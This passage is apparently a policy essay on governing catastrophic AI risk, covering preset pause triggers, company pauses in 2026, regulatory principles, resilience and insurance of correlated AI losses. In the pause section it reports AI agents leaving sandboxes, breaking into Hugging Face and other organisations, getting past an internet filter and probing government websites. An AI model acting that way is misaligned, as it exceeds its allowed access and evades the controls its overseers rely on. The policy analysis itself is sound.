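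Deciding beforehand when to stop matters because stopping is expensive and the evidence is usually unclear at the time. A rule that halted all hacking tests as soon as an agent left its sandbox would have stopped OpenAI's tests in May 2026, more than six weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

### The 2026 pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work later that year.

| Pause | What preceded it | What stopped | What restarted it |
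|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, early August | The company could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "Critical" level for hacking | Internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls | Meeting the controls |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | The Hugging Face breach | Some training of its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run for longer | The company's own decision, on 28 August for the largest run |
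| Anthropic, reported 31 August | Its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests | Outside hacking tests, and riskier training exercises for several weeks | No public trigger |
| OpenAI, late September | An agent in training got past an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot | Training, testing and other tool use by its most capable models | The company's confidence in added safeguards |

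The early August pause came closest to a preset trigger. OpenAI's safety framework already defined a Critical level, and Reuters reported that the company paused Astra work that did not meet its strengthened controls. The capability threshold worked even though nobody knew how likely an attack was.

OpenAI seems to have improvised more after the Hugging Face breach. Axios reported in August that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on models it was preparing for release. OpenAI also planned to rewrite its safety rules, which suggests that the old ones had not specified how to respond. It restarted its largest planned run on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*, which it published in September.

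By September OpenAI was reacting faster. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent got past the filter on 20 September and that OpenAI stopped the affected training run. By 25 September the company had said it would also pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked this wider pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. If outsiders disagree about what caused a pause, they can't easily predict whether the same event would lead to another.

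The restart condition is also weak, because OpenAI decides when it is confident enough to restart. A stronger condition would require a result that others could check, such as independent testers failing to get an agent out of the repaired sandbox. The stock exchanges' rule is useful partly because the people who lose money during a halt can't end it.

Anthropic described its pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). Earlier that year, it had withdrawn a much broader promise, made in its original policy, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the version that took effect on 24 February, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

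There is a good reason for the change, since a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But the exception would apply when companies are racing closely, which is also when they have the strongest reasons to cut corners. The summer pauses suggest that companies find it easier to stop one risky activity for a few weeks than to stop all development. A trigger that bound every leading company would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of stopping. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate its pace, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that companies needed to pace frontier development. Neither statement specified an event that would make them all stop.

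### Preparing for risks that nobody has described

Some planners assume that precautions will fail. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, draws on Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents to argue that damaging AI incidents may happen regularly. He wants countries to compete on how much they gain from AI after subtracting the damage. A country that gains $100 billion from AI and loses $60 billion to accidents does worse than one that gains $80 billion and loses $20 billion. His argument concerns incidents well below a national catastrophe, so it doesn't show that resilience is enough for the worst incidents.

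Incident reporting turns a surprise at one company into a known risk for the others. Trout and colleagues recommend compulsory disclosure of severe AI incidents and a voluntary, anonymous database for less severe ones. They model the database on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs. Pilots can tell NASA about their mistakes without revealing their identity to the regulator, so they report near misses that nobody would otherwise hear about.

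Emergency response requires people with the authority to act before they understand the cause. They need to know whom to call at the AI company, how to cut off a model's access and which services to restore first. Redundancy gives them more time. A hospital that can return to paper records for a week can keep operating without knowing why its software failed. But a second AI system may be little help as a backup if it runs on the same model, because one fault could disable both.

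A company's ability to halt a model also depends on whether its customers have prepared for a halt. If thousands of hospitals need a model to treat patients, switching it off could kill people, so the company may hesitate. Halting the model is easier if each hospital has a backup that it has tested recently.

### Kolt's five principles

The legal scholar Kolt (2024), in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, offers five principles for regulating AI's largest risks:

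1. *Anticipate large harms.* Governments should measure what new systems can do, require companies to disclose their own findings, and protect employees who report dangers.
2. *Use several unrelated methods.* A government could regulate chip makers, AI developers and the businesses that use AI, so that one failure doesn't bring down every protection. It could also have several regulators.
3. *Make regulation able to grow.* People can't review every decision by systems that make millions of them, so regulators will need automated tools of their own.
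4. *Experiment.* Governments should test new rules and drop those that don't work.
5. *Give more weight to the worst outcomes.* A cost-benefit analysis should not treat a catastrophe as just another entry in the average.

Kolt's example of an experiment is a scheme that pays people to find dangerous flaws in AI systems. The government would randomly assign participants to groups with different rewards and see which group reported the most useful flaws. It would then secretly plant flaws in some systems and check whether participants found them. This would measure how much the scheme misses, which counting reports can't do.

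His fifth principle can change a decision. Suppose a rule costs $2 billion a year, prevents $1 billion a year in ordinary harm, and halves a 0.1 percent annual chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. Halving that chance is worth an average of $500 million a year, so the benefits total $1.5 billion and the rule fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. If the government gives catastrophic losses triple weight, the benefits rise to $2.5 billion and the rule passes. Disagreement about the rule may therefore be about that weight rather than about AI.

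Like Sunstein, Kolt rejects a precautionary principle that puts safety above everything else, but he wants prevention where compensation could not repair the harm. He imagines attackers exploiting a flaw in an AI system that controls aviation and causing deaths on the scale of 11 September 2001, followed by a war.

Kolt's title is a little misleading. He uses "black swan" for the COVID-19 pandemic and the 2008 financial crisis, which others consider foreseeable, and his first principle is that governments should foresee such events. Most of his proposals suit dangers that people can describe but not measure. Of his proposals, the call for unrelated methods is the most useful against a true surprise, because nobody has to guess which method will fail.

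He also noticed that researchers had a database of incidents involving AI products in use, but no equivalent for incidents during research and development. This gap mattered later, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

### Resilience or restricted access?

Narayanan and Kapoor favor resilience more strongly than Kolt does. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its effects to spread over decades. They want governments to help society withstand AI's dangers, and mostly oppose policies that limit who can have powerful models.

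They have two main objections to restricting access. First, the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so restrictions would have to become harsher over time, and criminals could ignore licensing rules. Second, if restrictions left only a few models in use, a flaw in one could affect a large part of the economy, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A society that relied on keeping models secret would also be badly prepared if someone stole one.

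The essay sorts measures for resilience into four groups:

- *Protecting institutions*, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
- *Building knowledge and skill*, for instance through research on AI risks, openness from developers and technical experts in government.
- *Preparing defences*, such as early warnings, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and help for software makers that use AI to find their own flaws.
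- *Spreading AI more widely*, through competition, open models and several regulators.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the measures in all but the last group are worth taking whatever happens with AI. They acknowledge that spreading AI more widely could make a superintelligent system harder to control, but they still recommend spreading it cautiously and staying ready to change course.

Their case is convincing for many forms of misuse. Controls on dangerous biological materials work against attackers whichever AI model they use, and even if they use none. Fixing a flaw in hospital software protects the hospital from both human and AI hackers.

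Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience is weaker where harm is irreversible. Their essay uses two legal scholars' definition of resilience, which is a system's ability to keep its main functions after a shock. By that definition, no system can be resilient to ruin. The essay also advises governments to stay ready to change course, which is hard to reconcile with its support for releasing open models, because a government can't reverse a release after people have downloaded the model. Narayanan and Kapoor also say they are describing the outcome they consider most typical. Even if they are right about that outcome, planning for catastrophe has to cover less typical ones too.

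Temporarily restricting access can also make resilience measures more effective. Stephen Casper expects an open model to match today's best hacking models within months. If he is right, restricting those models won't prevent attacks for long. It could still give software makers time to find and repair the flaws first, but the delay helps little if nobody uses it.

### Why correlated losses are hard to insure

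Insurance works best when customers' losses are unrelated. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1 percent chance per year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, an insurer covering all of them can expect about 100 claims a year, and between about 80 and 120 in 95 percent of years. It can charge each business a little over $10,000 and almost always have enough to pay the claims.

Now suppose that all the businesses use one AI model, which has a 1 percent chance each year of a fault that harms every one of them. The insurer's average payout is still $100 million a year, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the remaining year. Insuring more businesses makes that loss larger, because the same fault harms them too.

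The real market is somewhere in between. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of business uses. If those three had equal shares, a fault at one could affect more than a quarter of an insurer's customers. An insurer can balance hurricanes in Florida against earthquakes in Japan because one doesn't cause the other. But Bolivar, in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, reports that a fault in a widely used model could cause losses in many countries and industries at once.

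For insurers, the size of a single loss matters less than whether many claims arrive at once. In *The coverage gap*, aicentral reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company but couldn't price a failure that produces thousands of claims at the same time. The Geneva Association, a research body for insurers, finds that generative AI does badly on several traditional tests of insurability because the largest possible losses are too big, average losses are high, and customers know more about their own risk than the insurer does.

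### The new AI exclusions

Most existing insurance cover for AI is accidental, because insurers wrote their general and cyber policies before AI agents were common. Many of these policies neither explicitly cover nor exclude the losses agents cause. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026 that the Hindustan Times republished, cites Aon's estimate that more than 90 percent of insured AI risk is "silent" in this way. Insurers collect no extra premium for this silent risk and may not know how much of it they carry.

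Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes three of them for general liability insurance. One removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. Another removes cover only for harms such as defamation, and the third applies to a business's products and finished work. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition of generative AI, which covers any model that is trained on data and can create content or responses. That would include nearly every chatbot and coding agent.

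It is less clear how many insurers will use the exclusions. AIG says it adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically, but it told a state regulator that it had no plans to apply the exclusions immediately. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that more insurers were filing exclusions with regulators, but that nobody would know how widely they applied until customers renewed their policies. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that some insurers exclude AI, some cover it explicitly and others do not mention it.

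Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers in October that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to go elsewhere. Marsh acts for the buyers of insurance, so it has an interest in broad cover. But with an explicit exclusion, a business knows it has no cover and can buy some or use AI more carefully, rather than perhaps finding out only after a loss because its policy was silent or ambiguous about AI.

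The specialist AI insurance policies on sale are small relative to the potential liabilities. The reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million in cover against errors by AI models. Insurers who specialise in AI told the Journal that the biggest developers may face liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. Those insurers would benefit from more demand, so their estimate may be too high, but a single $1 billion claim would still be 20 times Munich Re's limit.

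### Nuclear and terrorism backstops

Governments have helped to insure other risks that private insurers would not cover alone. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American nuclear operators have three levels of cover:

1. Each plant buys $500 million of private insurance.
2. If an accident costs more, the owners of all American reactors share the bill, up to about $166 million for each reactor.
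3. If that isn't enough, Congress decides how to pay the rest.

The first two levels provide about $16 billion. The Japanese government puts the cost of the Fukushima disaster at more than ¥20 trillion, well over $100 billion, so a comparable accident in the United States would quickly reach the third level.

Sharing the cost of an accident gives each nuclear plant owner a reason to care about the others' safety. After Three Mile Island, American utilities set up an institute that inspects plants and compares their performance. A similar cost-sharing arrangement for AI would have far fewer members. If five developers each promised $2 billion, the total would be only $10 billion, and one catastrophe could bankrupt several of the developers that were supposed to pay.

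After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers began excluding terrorism, and some lenders would not finance large buildings without terrorism cover. Congress responded in 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which requires insurers to offer the cover and commits the government to paying part of the largest losses. An insurer pays claims up to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums for the relevant types of insurance, and the government pays 80 percent of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $1.2 billion in claims would pay the first $200 million and $200 million of the remainder, and the government would pay $800 million. The government pays only if losses across the industry exceed $200 million, and the programme does not cover losses above $100 billion.

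Both laws limited what private insurers could lose, so insurers could price the smaller part of the risk. Neither law required a good estimate of the worst case. The laws also reassured investors. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with $100 billion in direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if insurers withdrew afterwards, as they did in 2001. That estimate depends on how far the panic spreads, but agreeing on a backstop before a disaster is clearly easier than arranging one during the disaster.

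Even if the government never pays out, a backstop gives companies that expect a rescue less reason to prevent a disaster. Congress could reduce this problem by charging AI companies for the backstop, which would compensate taxpayers for the risk they carry, and by refusing it to companies that fail safety inspections.

### Mutuals and catastrophe bonds

Trout proposes a law that would require the leading AI developers to insure against catastrophes, but not everyday errors. Ideally, they would insure through a mutual, an insurer they own together. Competing insurers might cut prices and inspections to win such large customers, but a single mutual would not have to. It could also pay for safety research that helps all its members. Trout would bar a developer from using an insurer it owned alone, because the developer would only be insuring itself.

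The proposal suits an industry with a few large companies and a shared reputation, because one disaster would probably bring stricter rules for all of them. But the members might agree to be lenient with each other, so outsiders would need to see the inspection results. Trout works for a company that insures AI agents, though he says it did not fund this research. He is also lead author of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which predicts that insurers could offer billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if they work together.

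Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from outside the insurance industry. Investors might put $100 million into a fund and receive a high rate of interest. If a specified disaster happens within three years, the insurer takes the money; otherwise the investors get it back. They accept the risk partly because a hurricane has little effect on their other investments. An AI catastrophe could also cause share prices to fall, so investors would probably want more interest.

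The bond's terms also need to define exactly what counts as the disaster. In 2017 the World Bank arranged bonds and similar contracts to help poor countries in a pandemic. They paid about $196 million for COVID-19, but only in April 2020, because the conditions required the disease to spread and kill for some time first. An AI bond could pay out after an event that is easy to measure, such as a major model being unavailable for 48 hours. It would pay quickly for an outage but nothing for a stolen model, because it would cover only the disasters defined in its terms.

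In September six technology companies signed a voluntary agreement on safety controls. The next month David Sacks, a member of a new White House task force on AI, suggested that insurers could refuse to cover executives against lawsuits if someone had reported a safety problem internally under that agreement. This would punish executives who ignored warnings, but it might also encourage them to keep warnings from being written down. It would work better alongside a legal duty to report.

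### Two ways to misjudge a risk

People can misclassify a risk by calling a visible one unforeseeable or by treating an unmeasured one as routine. Tokyo Electric made the first mistake when it described the Fukushima tsunami as beyond anyone's assumptions, although its own staff had calculated a similar wave. Such claims excuse the people who ignored the warning. They also discourage cheap, specific precautions, such as moving a generator uphill, because people don't prepare for a flood they consider unimaginable.

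Treating an unmeasured risk as routine also does damage because people may take more risk when they see a reassuring number. A bank with a low value at risk may borrow more, and an AI company with a low risk estimate may release a model it would otherwise have held back. People can end up less safe than if they had made no estimate. Some insurers may already be overconfident in this way. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at the Lloyd's insurance market thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey of businesses, only one in five had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap is only suggestive.

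Insurers have arguably made two opposite mistakes with AI. Under silent cover, where a policy neither mentions nor excludes AI, they treated AI agents as ordinary software. In their broadest exclusions, they treat every AI risk, from a chatbot's typing error to the collapse of a power grid, as equally impossible to price.

Each mistake has a fairly simple check. Before calling an event unforeseeable, an official can check whether anyone has already described it and what they recommended. Before calling a risk routine, an analyst can ask which past cases the estimate came from, and whether the plan would still be acceptable if the true probability were ten times higher. If one mistake would cause permanent harm and the other would only waste money, it makes sense to accept more waste.

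Carpenter and colleagues hope their cycle of stories and estimates will reduce both complacency and overreaction. They worry about the "Lucretius problem", the habit of assuming that the worst event so far is the worst that can happen. A detailed story can challenge that assumption.

### Tools that help either way

Some tools are useful even if people have classified the risk wrongly.

| Tool | If the danger is one that people expected | If it is a surprise |
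|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Improves estimates of how often it happens | Warns other companies about a new kind of failure |
| Staged release | Shows whether the safeguards work | Limits how many people the failure can reach |
| Independent backups for hospitals, power and water | Keep services running during a cyberattack | Keep them running whatever caused the failure |
| Controls on dangerous biological materials | Block a known route to a weapon | Also block some routes that a model has newly suggested |
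| The ability to halt a model | Lets a company act when a trigger is met | Limits the damage while people look for the cause |

Insurance that depends on a well-estimated premium doesn't belong on this list, because an unexpectedly large loss can bankrupt the insurer. Neither does a permanent ban on more capable models, which would be very expensive if the danger turned out to be small. Either could still be the right choice, but only for someone with good reason to trust their view of the risk.

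The tools in the table also need regular practice. Without it, a company may discover only during an emergency that a customer has its own copy of a model, or that the employee who can shut it down is on holiday. The American rule on portable nuclear equipment doesn't require drills, but an AI regulator could require them, and might occasionally ask a company to switch off its best model in an unannounced drill.
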